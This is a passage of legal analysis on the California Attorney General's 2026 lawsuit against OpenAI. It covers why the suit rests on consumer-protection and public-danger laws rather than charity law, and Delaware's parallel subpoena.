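Bonta wrote in his 22 November newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags and failed to keep its models secure" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). As of early December, this is the latest public development in the case. Even a straightforward lawsuit of this size would normally take years to reach trial.

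### Why Bonta did not need the charity's mission to sue

In the complaint's opening paragraphs, Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public but does not mention the nonprofit's duty to its mission. Neither of the two laws named on the first page concerns charities, and the listed claims do not include a breach of the October 2025 memorandum. The state did not list a separate claim under charity law, but it could still bring that law into the case because a suit under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a violation of almost any other law. Christopher Lamerdin, the deputy who questioned OpenAI about its charitable assets in 2024, is not among the eight state lawyers named under Bonta.

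| | Charity law | The 2025 memorandum | The laws in Bonta's suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the state can sue most directly | The nonprofit and its directors | The nonprofit | Both the nonprofit and the PBC |
| What it must show | The directors neglected the mission or endangered charitable assets | OpenAI broke a specific promise | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or deceptive, or it created a public danger |
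| Typical remedy | Stopping a transaction or removing a director | Making OpenAI keep the promise | Required safeguards, penalties or repayment |

In May 2025, Hedley and his co-authors warned that, short of a crime, the attorneys general would have no direct authority over a PBC board that put profit ahead of the mission. The lawsuit shows that they underestimated the attorneys general's powers under other laws. Bonta can sue the PBC directly when it deceives or endangers the public, and he could have done so even if OpenAI had carried out its December 2024 plan to remove the nonprofit's control. The suit is therefore not evidence that the safeguards OpenAI accepted in October 2025 are working.

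These general laws still don't cover much of what the April signatories cared about. Suppose OpenAI builds AGI safely and describes it honestly, but uses it mainly to enrich its investors. That would be neither deceptive nor a public nuisance, but it would go against the nonprofit's purpose. Only charity law would let an attorney general ask a court whether the nonprofit's directors had done enough to prevent it.

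Bonta had practical reasons to avoid a case about the mission, which would have depended on why the directors made their decisions. In the lawsuit he filed, he can instead compare OpenAI's public promises with its conduct. The case also lets his lawyers demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath. They may learn what the SSC knew about the tests, and the memorandum leaves Bonta free to bring a charity claim later.

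The suit also puts California Attorney General Bonta in an awkward position. When he agreed not to oppose the restructuring, he said OpenAI's concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", but he now alleges that OpenAI repeatedly put growth first. He has also sued the charity whose assets he is supposed to protect, so any penalty the nonprofit pays could reduce the money available for its mission. A judge could make the PBC pay instead, but the nonprofit would still bear part of the cost as a shareholder.

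### Delaware's subpoena

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had itself written to Bonta and Jennings. In a letter on 6 April, weeks before the trial of Musk's lawsuit, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged them to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

By the autumn both attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware's justice department had subpoenaed the company after the Hugging Face incident. Jennings does not appear to have sued over the incident by early December.

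An investigation in Delaware could address the April letter's argument more directly than California's lawsuit does, because Jennings can enforce both the nonprofit directors' duties and the conditions of her Statement of No Objection. If her investigators find that OpenAI's directors broke the mission-first rule on safety, she could ask a court to enforce it.
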